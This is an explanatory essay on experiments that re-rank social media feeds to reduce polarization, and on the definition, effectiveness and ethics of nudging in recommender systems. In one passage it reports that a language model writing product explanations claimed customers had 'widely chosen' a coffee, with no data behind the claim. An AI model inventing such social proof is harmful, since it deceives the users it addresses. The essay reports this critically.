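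Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. There was also a small decline, of 0.038 standard deviations, in people's reports of their experiences on the platforms, which covered whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. All four changes are significant at the 1 percent level.

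Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. The estimate for well-being is fairly precise, and an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. The estimate for news knowledge is much less precise and is consistent with anything from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.07.

The team had registered ten primary outcomes in advance. Across ten independent tests, the chance that at least one would pass the 5 percent significance threshold by luck is about 40 percent. The results for experiences and time would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, but the result for polarization would not. The polarization result is still more credible than an isolated significant result, because most of the methods were meant to reduce polarization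 and all five estimates are in the same direction.

In the table, a dagger marks estimates significant at the 5 percent level. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes a day.

| Method | Polarization | Reported experiences | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on all three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.26 |
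| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | 0.48† | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | 0.36† | 0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | 0.06 | −0.51† | −0.30† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | 0.19 | −0.03 |

Two methods, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", significantly reduced polarization on their own. This doesn't show that they work better than the other three, because the differences between methods could easily be due to chance. "Diverse Approval", the purest form of bridging-based ranking in the experiment, had the smallest estimated effect.

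Add News was meant to teach people about the news. It didn't measurably do so, but it did reduce polarization. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes both made users' experiences worse. Stray and colleagues suggest this may be because news can be depressing, because posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant, and because both methods show posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The last explanation is incomplete, because Diverse Approval also showed posts from such accounts and had almost no effect on experiences.

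### How far the result reaches

All the participants were American, and about 62 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. At least 30 percent of their social media use had to be on a computer, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. On average they spent less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, which is little exposure to any feed.

Many people also dropped out. The team contacted over 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. The treatment and control groups lost people at about the same rate, so drop-out probably didn't create the difference between them. But the results describe people willing to keep a researcher's extension running for months, who may be more patient than most with a feed they didn't choose.

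The whole study lasted six months, but people had used a new feed for less time than that when they answered the surveys. The Jigsaw methods began in early September and the others in early October, and the methods that add posts did not reach Facebook until 21 October. The first follow-up survey opened eight days later. More people answered that survey than the final one, so the estimates give more weight to the effects of short exposure.

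The effect may also depend on X use. Among people who hadn't used X just before the experiment, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which is not significant. When the researchers excluded only the people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate stayed at 0.027, so the evidence that X use matters is weak.

The pooled estimate averages five quite different treatments. It shows whether changes designed by informed researchers tend to reduce polarization. A company that wants to adopt one of these changes needs the separate estimates, which are less certain.

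### A stronger dose on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change, which they described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study the following year. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. It flagged any post that expressed at least four of them. Flagged posts made up about 11 percent of people's feeds.

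The trial lasted ten days, and the first three were used only to measure normal behaviour. For the next week, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down one group's feeds, which reduced the group's exposure to them by 91 percent. In a parallel experiment, the extension added flagged posts that matched people's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the trial.

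| Change in the feed | Warmth toward the other party | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More flagged posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the survey after the trial showed no lasting difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

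Stray and colleagues present their 1.5 degrees as similar to this 2.1, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. On the wider index, only about half of the change came from warming to the other side. If the same is true of the thermometer, warmth toward the other party rose by less than one degree.

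There are plausible reasons for a smaller effect. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, about five times as long as the other experiment's participants spent on three platforms. Piccardi and colleagues also asked their own participants to use X only through the browser, and recruited only people whose feeds contained a reasonable amount of politics.

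Their method also moved posts without deleting any. Chenyan Jia, one of the lead researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team was cautious about removing posts because of possible concerns about censorship. The most successful reordering method in the larger experiment likewise pushed hostile posts down and raised constructive ones, and it did not significantly worsen people's experiences.

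### Removing an algorithm and replacing its objective

Earlier experiments had found no effect on polarization. During the 2020 election, Meta worked with academics who gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, an institute at George Washington University. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Other experiments in the project reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. None of these changes affected political attitudes, according to the introduction to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers.

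Ranking may still affect polarization. A chronological feed doesn't favour civil posts, so it may contain only slightly less hostility than the engagement-ranked feed it replaces, and more of other divisive content. A ranker that targets hostile posts can remove nearly all of them.

Suppose 11 of every 100 posts are hostile under engagement ranking, 9 in a chronological feed and 1 after re-ranking. If seeing one fewer hostile post per 100 makes people feel 0.2 degrees warmer toward the other party, the chronological feed raises warmth by 0.4 degrees and re-ranking by 2. An experiment would need about 25 times as many people to detect the smaller effect as reliably as the larger one.

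Switching an algorithm off also can't undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues examined this by randomly assigning 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

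Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and current events, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not produce a comparable shift in the other direction, and the estimate is precise enough to rule one out.

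The likely explanation is that people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to, so they still saw those accounts' posts after turning it off. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If something similar happened on Facebook, the Meta experiments could have found no effect even though the algorithm had influenced people earlier.

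This explanation isn't certain, because people had chosen their original feeds. The minority who preferred a chronological feed may react differently to political posts, and adjusting for age, education and similar traits can't rule that out. The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says that engagement ranking could amplify other political views elsewhere, and that the findings complement the Meta studies rather than contradict them.

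Persistent follows don't explain every null result. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, even switching from a chronological feed to X's engagement ranking for seven weeks apparently didn't change affective polarization (hostility to the other party). The experiments that did reduce polarization directly changed the kinds of posts people saw.

The X study also shows that a feed can change people's political opinions without changing how they feel about the parties. None of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's ten primary outcomes measured policy views, so Add News, for example, might have moved people toward one party's positions without the published results showing it.

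### Small effects on many people

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small for an individual. If we picked one person with an altered feed and one from the control group at random, the first would be less polarized about 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the altered feed had no effect.

Stray and colleagues note that the thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, since the gap would still be about 39 degrees. They also cite a review in which other methods of reducing polarization, mostly single conversations or exercises, had an average effect of 5.4 degrees. Those effects tend to fade, and each use of these methods takes somebody's time, whereas a platform can keep a ranking in place for all its users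 indefinitely.

That advantage depends on the effect lasting. The researchers argue that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so the experiment probably measured a stable result. They did not test whether the effect grew or shrank after that.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted one of these methods. The change would reach phones. People who became less polarized would share less divisive material. And politicians, journalists and other creators would have a reason to write posts that the new ranking favours.

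The first reason is the easiest to estimate. If a participant did half her scrolling on a computer and the effect grew in proportion, extending the intervention to her phone would double the effect to about 3 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues gave people a much larger dose for a week and got an effect of about 2 degrees, which suggests that proportional growth is optimistic.

The other two reasons could matter more, but an experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals can't measure them. Creators might also exploit the ranking. A politician who learns that it rewards personal stories can open an attack on her opponents with one. The classifiers are open to this kind of exploitation. The team had to drop its nuance classifier because it mostly responded to the length of a comment, and on a real platform it would have rewarded people for writing longer comments.

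Members of the team are now building such feeds for Bluesky, which will show whether people choose them. But people who opt in will differ from those who don't, so this alone won't show what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed.

### "Without sacrificing engagement"

Stray and colleagues promise less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement" in their paper's full title, but time on Facebook fell by nearly 7 percent, a serious cost for a business that sells advertising. The loss was only 22 seconds a day because participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser. Time on X rose by about 11 percent, or 19 seconds a day, and time on Reddit fell by about the same percentage.

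Across all three platforms, time spent fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2 percent. The drop is not significant at the 5 percent level, but the confidence interval extends to a loss of nearly 5 percent. The total is also a poor guide to what a company would do, because time gained by X doesn't compensate Facebook for the time it lost. Some of X's gain may have come from Facebook.

The paper describes its headline figures on time as averages over all five methods, but on every platform they match its separate estimate for the two Jigsaw methods to within about a thousandth of a minute. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who have the same sign-up date and the same starting date, and the researchers gave most of the control group the Jigsaw methods' September start. This left almost nobody to compare with users of the other three methods, which began in October.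 A simple average of the five separate estimates gives losses of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a gain of only 0.13 on X.

The claim is strongest for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic on X, where polarization fell over the whole trial and people used X for 0.48 minutes a day more. This is good evidence that X's own ranking did not maximize the time these people spent there, but it isn't evidence that they were glad to stay longer. Diverse Approval is a counterexample, because people used X for 0.51 minutes a day less with it.

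Piccardi and colleagues likewise report no significant effect on engagement. But when they reduced flagged posts, people reposted 0.46 percent of posts, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group, and liked 4.15 percent, compared with 4.96 percent. They acknowledge that these differences are all in the expected direction, and a study of this size could easily miss a real loss of engagement.

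Even so, the loss of time spent seems much smaller than with a chronological feed, which substantially reduced the time people spent on Meta's platforms with no measured reduction in polarization. If Facebook treated polarization as a constraint, the 7 percent loss of desktop time would be a first, rough indication of that constraint's shadow price. The results support the paper's title less well than the weaker claim in its abstract, that bridging content can help "without necessarily conflicting" with an engagement-driven business.

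## What counts as a nudge in a recommender, and how well nudges work

When Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts down people's feeds on X, anyone who wanted those posts could still scroll down to them. Many people would call this a nudge, a term the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in a 2008 book. In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) trace the concept to two ideas. *Choice architecture* is the environment in which people make decisions, such as the layout of a school cafeteria. *Libertarian paternalism* is the principle that whoever designs this environment may steer people toward better decisions, as long as they remain free to decide otherwise.

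A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing any option or greatly changing its price or the effort of choosing it. Thaler and Sunstein also require a nudge to benefit the person it steers, so an airline website that steers passengers into buying extras they don't need isn't nudging them. Leaving benefit out of the definition is more useful, because researchers can then test whether a given nudge helps people.

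### A user who wants to eat less meat

Suppose a woman tells a recipe app that she wants to eat less meat, though she still cooks it most evenings. The app could respond in several ways.

| Approach | What the app does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | Puts beef stew first because she is most likely to cook it |
| Nudge | Puts lentil stew first and beef stew third |
| Persuasion | Tells her that lentil stew is as filling as beef stew and costs less |
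| Restriction | Removes beef stew |
| Manipulation | Claims that most users cooked lentil stew tonight, with no data to support it |

Persuasion tries to change what a user believes or wants by giving her a message, while a nudge can work without telling her anything. In practice the two overlap, and Jesse and Jannach don't try to separate them strictly. For example, a label saying that a lentil dish is high in fibre makes the dish more prominent and also gives her a reason to cook it.

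The difference between a nudge and a restriction is a matter of degree. If a recipe app has 2,000 recipes and moves beef stew to position 1,500, a user can still cook it, but she will probably never see it unless she searches for it.

Manipulation bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning, though its exact definition is disputed. The false claim about other users is a clear case, because it exploits her tendency to follow the crowd. Reordering the list is harder to classify. It may work partly because she doesn't notice it, but any other order would influence her too.

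### Whether every ranking is a nudge

Jesse and Jannach argue that recommenders already nudge people, because showing a few items hides the rest and putting one at the top makes it easier to choose. Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis use the word more narrowly in *Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems*, for design elements that purposefully influence people toward some goal. They say that simply providing suggestions isn't enough to count as nudging.

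Suppose the woman cooks meat on five evenings a week with the app's usual ranking, on four if the order is random, and on three if lentil stew comes first. Compared with a random order, the usual ranking adds one meat dinner a week and the lentil ranking prevents one, so both influence what she cooks. An engagement ranking also has a purpose, which is to get her to click, so purpose alone doesn't distinguish the lentil ranking from the usual one.

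If every ranking is a nudge, the word no longer distinguishes attempts to change what people would otherwise choose. A workable compromise is to call something a nudge only relative to a stated baseline, usually the ranking the platform would otherwise show, and only if the designer can say which choices it should make more common. Under this definition, the usual ranking isn't a nudge, though it still influences what people choose.

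This definition fits a list of recipes better than a feed of short videos. In a feed, each video starts playing as soon as it appears, and the user can only watch it or swipe it away, so changing the ranking changes which videos she is offered as well as how easy each one is to choose.

### What a designer can change

Jesse and Jannach found 87 nudging mechanisms in the research literature, about half of which change the information people see. Researchers had tried only a small fraction of the 87 in recommenders. For a recommender, it helps to sort the mechanisms by the part of the choice they change.

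| What changes | Example in the recipe app |
|---|---|
| Order and prominence | Lentil stew moves to the top or gets a larger photo |
| Default | Her weekly plan starts with five meatless dinners, any of which she can swap |
| Added friction | Opening a meat recipe takes one extra tap |
| Explanation | The app says that it suggests lentil stew because she wanted to eat less meat |
| Feedback | The app tells her that she planned two dinners with meat this week and cooked five |

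A default affects her even if she does nothing, whereas feedback works only if she reads it and cares about the gap between her aims and her behaviour. Feedback also needs accurate records. If the app has no record of the meatless dinners she cooked without it, it will understate her progress. Friction turns into restriction as it grows. One extra tap gives her a moment to reconsider, but a ten-minute wait would make meat recipes useless to her when she is hungry.

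### Whose goal the nudge serves

Moving lentil stew to the top can serve different aims. If the woman asked for help eating less meat, it serves her stated value. If she never asked, but the company thinks she would be healthier without meat, the nudge serves a good that others have chosen for her. The company might also want to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from cattle, which would mainly benefit third parties.

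The aim determines what would count as success. If the woman asked for help, the company should find out whether she eats less meat and is glad of it. If the aim is her health, her cholesterol matters too. If the aim is to cut emissions, the nudge could succeed even if she enjoys her dinners less. The moral case for nudging her also depends on the aim.

Researchers have mostly tested nudges toward goals users hadn't set themselves, such as reading unfamiliar genres, buying greener products, seeing more varied news and going to bed earlier. Compass came closer to serving users' own aims, with reflection prompts that asked YouTube users about preferences they had written themselves.

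### How labels and explanations change choices

In February and March 2022, 1,064 users of the Brazilian book site Livros & Citações chose books for a reading list in an experimental app. Each reader named their favourite genres, then saw 24 books that alternated between those genres and others. For 520 readers, every book from another genre carried a label, such as "Recommended by Stephen King" or "90% liked this book". These readers took about 36 percent of their books from outside their favourite genres, compared with 30 percent for readers who saw no labels. Their lists weren't significantly longer, so the labels mainly changed which books people picked.

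*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested explanations as nudges. In the study, 262 people were asked to choose an instant coffee and 267 to choose a hotel. Each person saw four options that matched their stated preferences about equally well. Two of the four had a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. A language model wrote two sentences about each option. Depending on the group, the text for the sustainable options left the feature out, stated it plainly, described its benefits, or said that similar customers had chosen the product because of it.

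| | Not mentioned | Stated plainly | Benefits described | Other customers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sustainable option | 51% | 54% | 69% | 67% |
| Perceived impact of the sustainability information (1–7) | 4.01 | 5.21 | 5.68 | 5.34 |
| Difficulty of choosing (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.39 | 2.76 | 3.20 |
| Satisfaction with the choice (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 5.82 |

Describing the benefits raised the share of sustainable choices by 15 percentage points compared with a plain statement, with a rough 95 percent interval of 3 to 27 points. The plain statement led people to rate the information as much more convincing and informative, but hardly changed what they chose. A company that relied on a survey about the explanations would have thought the plain statement worked.

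The conditions favoured the nudge. Nobody paid for the coffee or the hotel, and the researchers hid real brands, prices and customer ratings. The four options were otherwise so similar that a sentence about recycling could decide the choice. It would probably have less effect on someone who strongly preferred beef stew to lentil stew.

The claims about other customers also lacked evidence. The prompt that Halimeh and colleagues published gave the language model the product's attributes and the user's preferences, but no data on what anyone else had bought. The model still wrote that customers had "widely chosen" a coffee for its packaging. The researchers checked the packaging claims, and over 99 percent passed, but the check didn't cover the claims about customers. In the book app, three of the twelve labels on each list gave an invented number of people who had added the book that day.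 A platform that copied these messages without real figures would be deceiving its users. The result for benefits is more useful, because a company can describe a real benefit without inventing claims about other customers.

Modre and colleagues tried to interest people in a wider range of news. In an online survey, 117 people chose which of four articles they would like to read on each of three topics: climate, migration and veganism. One article per topic differed from the others in features such as tone, political perspective or viewpoint. People who saw no nudge chose it 8.8 percent of the time. A label presenting varied reading as something other people do and approve of raised this to 23.7 percent.

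That is a large relative increase, but the different article was unpopular to begin with, and the label only brought it up to about 25 percent, the share it would get if people chose at random among the four articles. The evidence is also weaker than the number of choices suggests, because only 31 people saw the label and each chose three times.

Another group saw feedback that their past reading had been one-sided. They chose the different article 14.6 percent of the time, which wasn't significantly more often than the group without a nudge. But the researchers had no record of what these people had read, so the feedback described hypothetical behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to accurate feedback about the gap between what they value and what they read.

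A news app can also vary the recommendations themselves, without labelling them. In a field test of one such app, politically varied recommendations did not significantly change how much people used the app or how useful they found it. Modre and colleagues report that the varied recommendations were associated with more tolerance of competing views.

### Choosing something and being glad of it

The readers who saw labels in the book app picked more books from other genres. But among the 762 people who completed a questionnaire afterwards, those who had seen labels were slightly less satisfied with their choices and with the app, and less inclined to use the app again or to read the books on their lists. The differences were all below 5 percent, and average answers stayed above 4 out of 5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences, because five of the twelve questions showed a significant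 one, and all five favoured the group without labels.

The labels may have drawn readers' attention to books that didn't suit them. Readers with labels also found it less clear why the app had recommended the books, and they took 331 seconds to choose on average, compared with 252 for the others. They may have been more interested, or the labels may have made choosing harder. A nudge that leads a reader to add a book to her list doesn't change what she reads if she never opens it.

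A nudge doesn't have to make people less satisfied. In Halimeh and colleagues' experiments, satisfaction was almost the same in every group, and people found the choice easier when the explanation described benefits. In earlier experiments on food choices, combining a default with information about other people's choices was especially effective and didn't reduce satisfaction either.

But the people who chose coffee hadn't drunk it when they answered, and the readers hadn't read their new books. Their answers show how they felt about making the choice, which can differ from how they feel about its consequences. The woman with the recipe app might be pleased to choose lentil stew at six o'clock and still be hungry at nine. Or she might grumble every evening but be glad at the end of the month that she had eaten less meat. To find out, the company could turn the nudge on for a random half of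 the users who had asked for help. The next day, it could ask users in both halves whether they were glad of what they cooked. After a month, it could ask them how often they had eaten meat, including in meals that didn't come from the app.

### When the recommender learns from the nudge

A nudge also produces new behavioural data, and a recommender that learns from this data may change the feed in ways nobody intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign to reduce late-night use of one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each user's bonus ended once she had received one clip. The platform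 didn't pause the feed or make it harder to watch another video.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second received a reminder. During the campaign, the bonus increased use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. If the whole effect came from people who received a reminder because of the bonus, their night-time use nearly doubled.

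The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little of the entertainment they liked. The clips revealed this interest, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. The recommender ranks videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, so if someone watched a reminder to the end because they took it seriously, it could easily treat that as a sign that they wanted more celebrity videos.

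Some of the evidence supports this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up nearly 4 percent more of the treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, and categories popular with fans of celebrity content tended to gain the most. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same. But celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03 to about 2.04 percent of recommendations. Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better matching, but they can't rule out that the celebrities made people feel more attached to the app, so the cause of the increase in late-night use is less certain than the increase itself.

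The experiment is weak evidence against sleep reminders in general, because nobody tested a plain text reminder or one that interrupted the feed. The platform could have tested the explanation directly by excluding responses to the reminders from the recommender's training data. The researchers describe the new feeds as a better match for people's preferences, but they didn't ask users whether they were glad they had stayed up, and those who wanted to be asleep by two might disagree.

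Luo and colleagues measured how long the effect lasted. Night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks after the campaign, while total use stayed roughly 1 percent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. The experiments on books, coffee, hotels and news had no such follow-up. In other settings, rearranging food on display still affected people's choices several weeks later, but a default that promoted unfamiliar genres to music listeners quickly lost its effect. Their listening still moved somewhat toward those genres.

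In a recommender, a nudge can have a lasting effect even if the user's habits haven't changed. If the woman cooks lentil stew because it came first, the app may learn to recommend more lentil dishes and keep doing so after the company removes the nudge. But if the nudge is a video of a famous chef praising lentils, the app may learn that she likes the chef and start recommending his videos about steak.

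## Whether nudging people toward their stated values is justified

Suppose the recipe app's nudge works, and the woman who wanted to eat less meat now eats less of it. The company still needs a justification for steering her. The strongest argument has four premises:

1. The app has to put its recipes in some order.
2. No order is neutral, because any order makes some choices more likely than others.
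3. The woman has said what she values.
4. An order that steers her toward what she values serves an end she holds.

The app's usual engagement ranking also steers her, but toward whatever she is most likely to click. If the premises are true, putting lentil stew first seems to respect her more than the usual ranking does.

### Unavoidable influence and deliberate influence

The first two premises are hard to deny. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, cites a 2015 estimate that the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at only 300. Any order would therefore have hidden most of them. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies to critics that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture, and that a nudge leaves them free to choose.

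Some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that anyone may arrange the options in order to change what people choose. A cafeteria manager who puts the cake wherever there is room influences her customers without trying to. In a 2010 essay quoted at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that influence is permissible when nobody can avoid it, but add that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

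The objection that a nudge is calculated to change behaviour applies equally to engagement ranking, so it gives no reason to prefer engagement ranking to the nudge. It does favour an order that nobody designed to change behaviour, such as an alphabetical list of recipes or a chronological feed. An alphabetical list still favours apple pie, and a chronological feed favours people who post often, but nobody chose these orders for those effects. The argument for the nudge therefore supports it over engagement ranking but doesn't show that either is better than a plainer order, and users who don't want to be steered should be able to choose a plainer order.

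Hausman and Welch also distinguish between an employer who gives employees a new option by offering a voluntary pension plan and one who pushes them toward an option by designing a plan around their known weaknesses. A recommender often does both. When the app finds a lentil recipe the woman would never have discovered, it adds to her options, which is easy to justify. When it puts that recipe first because people tend to pick whatever comes first, the company needs the other two premises to justify doing so.

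### Whether she means what she says

The woman may have asked for less meat because all her friends were giving it up, or she may have asked two years ago and forgotten. The platform may also have influenced her answer by making the choice sound admirable on its sign-up page. Yeung reviews evidence that people's privacy preferences depend heavily on default settings and website design, and their preferences about a feed may be just as easy to influence.

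People may not have a settled preference to discover. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, describes Mary, a borderline diabetic who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. Mary believes her real values are those of the person who refuses dessert, but she could be wrong. She might be an epicure who hasn't yet shaken off a strict upbringing. Hausman agrees with critics of the "inner rational agent" that people often construct their preferences as they choose.

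Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". But people may approve of whatever a nudge leads them to choose, just as a voter who has been converted may approve of her conversion, so their approval is only weak evidence that the nudge helped.

Hausman proposes relying on prudential rules of thumb instead. For example, fruit is a healthier dessert than mousse, being healthier is good, and mousse has no other benefit of general importance. He thinks this is enough to justify putting the fruit in front, because anyone who wants mousse can still take it. Rules like these can support a reminder to sleep or a warning about fraud. But a platform can't use them to decide whether a user should see more science or more comedy, so it still has to ask users about most of what a feed contains.

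A user's answer about what she wants from a recommender can deserve respect even if it doesn't reveal a true self. A waiter brings what a customer ordered without checking whether the order expresses her deepest values, and she can change it. Similarly, a user's request to a recommender can be a decision about how it should work for her. The request has authority only if she can easily see, change and withdraw it. The platform should also word its question neutrally and check again later.

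The app can respect both the woman's taps and her request for less meat by putting lentils first and leaving beef stew on the list. Yeung describes a liberal view on which people's choices about their own lives deserve respect because they are theirs, however foolish. A defender of engagement ranking could say that clicks are such choices too. But when the woman taps on beef stew, she is choosing a dinner, and it is her request for less meat that is a choice about how the app should rank tomorrow's recipes.

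### Help that may weaken self-control

Whether a nudge serves the woman's own ends depends on why she cooks meat. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) distinguishes six kinds of behaviour that a nudge might try to correct. The table applies them to the recipe app.

| Bovens's category | Why she cooks meat | Does the nudge serve an end she holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She doesn't know which meatless dishes are filling | Yes |
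| Inertia | She repeats last week's dinners | Yes |
| Weakness of will | Beef is more tempting at six o'clock | Yes |
| Queasiness | Thinking about where meat comes from upsets her, so she puts off changing her diet | Yes |
| Exception | Most people like her are glad to eat less meat, but she is sure she wouldn't be | No |
| Social benefits | Eating less meat would help others, but she doesn't want to | No |

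Her request makes one of the first four more likely. Even so, the nudge may do harm over time. Bovens worries that people who get constant help will stop taking responsibility for themselves, which he calls *infantilisation*. A teacher who raises her voice quietens the class at first, but may have to shout louder every term. Similarly, the woman might come to cook lentils only when the app puts them first. Bovens recalls Adam Smith's view that people learn self-command best through adversity, and a person who always has help may miss the chance to learn it.

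Hausman and Welch also worry that nudges reduce people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* (Gingerich, 2015) quotes their warning that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". In the literature on recommenders, *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling". If a feed preselects what people see, they may get less practice at judging what deserves their attention.

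The reply is that asking for help can itself be an exercise of self-control. Bovens gives the example of a dieter who rearranges his own fridge to put the carrots in front. He may not be acting autonomously when he later picks them up because they are in front, but he was when he put them there. Engagement rankings are also a poor way to learn self-control, because they use data from each lapse to target temptations better, while the user's willpower may stay the same.

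A nudge could also build a habit, as people acquire a taste for what they repeatedly choose. Bovens says that which effect dominates is an empirical question, and a hard one, because comparing populations can't show whether paternalism makes people less responsible or irresponsible people attract paternalism. A platform can avoid that problem by nudging a random half of users, as in the test suggested earlier, and returning everyone to the ordinary ranking after three months. If both halves cooked meat five evenings a week before the nudge, and in the month after it ended the nudged half cooked it four evenings a week and the others five, a habit would have survived. If the nudged half cooked it six evenings a week, the nudge would have left them worse at managing alone.

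Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, proposes measuring autonomy with psychological questionnaires. The Index of Autonomous Functioning, for example, covers whether people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience and resist outside control. The platform could give this questionnaire to both halves, but it measures a fairly general trait, so it might miss damage confined to how someone uses one app.

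### When the steering adapts to her

A cafeteria that puts fruit before cake treats every customer the same way every day. Yeung argues that personalised steering is so much more powerful than this kind of nudge that it needs its own name, *hypernudge*. She compares a speed hump, which slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers, with Google Maps, which suggests a route to each driver. If the driver ignores it, Google Maps calculates another from the car's new position and the current traffic.

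Such a system adjusts to each user's behaviour and to trends across all its users, and it collects data that the company may use for other purposes. It can also affect millions of people at once. In one experiment that Yeung discusses, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether the emotions expressed in the feeds would affect what those users posted.

The recipe app could learn that the woman is easiest to influence when she is tired, and try a different photo each time she refuses lentils. She might learn to ignore a fixed default, but a hypernudge can change once she starts ignoring it. She can't easily compare notes with a friend either, because the friend's app shows something else.

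Engagement rankings already adapt in these ways, so hypernudging is no reason to keep them. But it shows that a good aim isn't enough. Google Maps is acceptable to most drivers partly because they enter the destination and it doesn't pressure them to take the suggested route. A recommender could work the same way, learning which lentil recipes the woman likes without learning when she is least able to refuse. If she chose beef, it would show her the recipe and leave the subject alone until the next day.

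### Hidden influence toward a good end

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Under this definition, an app can manipulate a person even when its aim isn't bad. Suppose a woman wants to eat less meat, and her recipe app detects that she is lonely on Fridays. If the app, without telling her, uses this to illustrate its lentil recipes with pictures of happy families, it is manipulating her. In their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018), they argue that such hidden influence undermines autonomy by subverting a person's power to decide.

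A reply to them, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. Suppose a friend tricks the woman into visiting a vegetarian restaurant, where she reads the menu, thinks it over and decides to stay. That decision seems to be her own, but she could reasonably object to the trick even if she remained autonomous.

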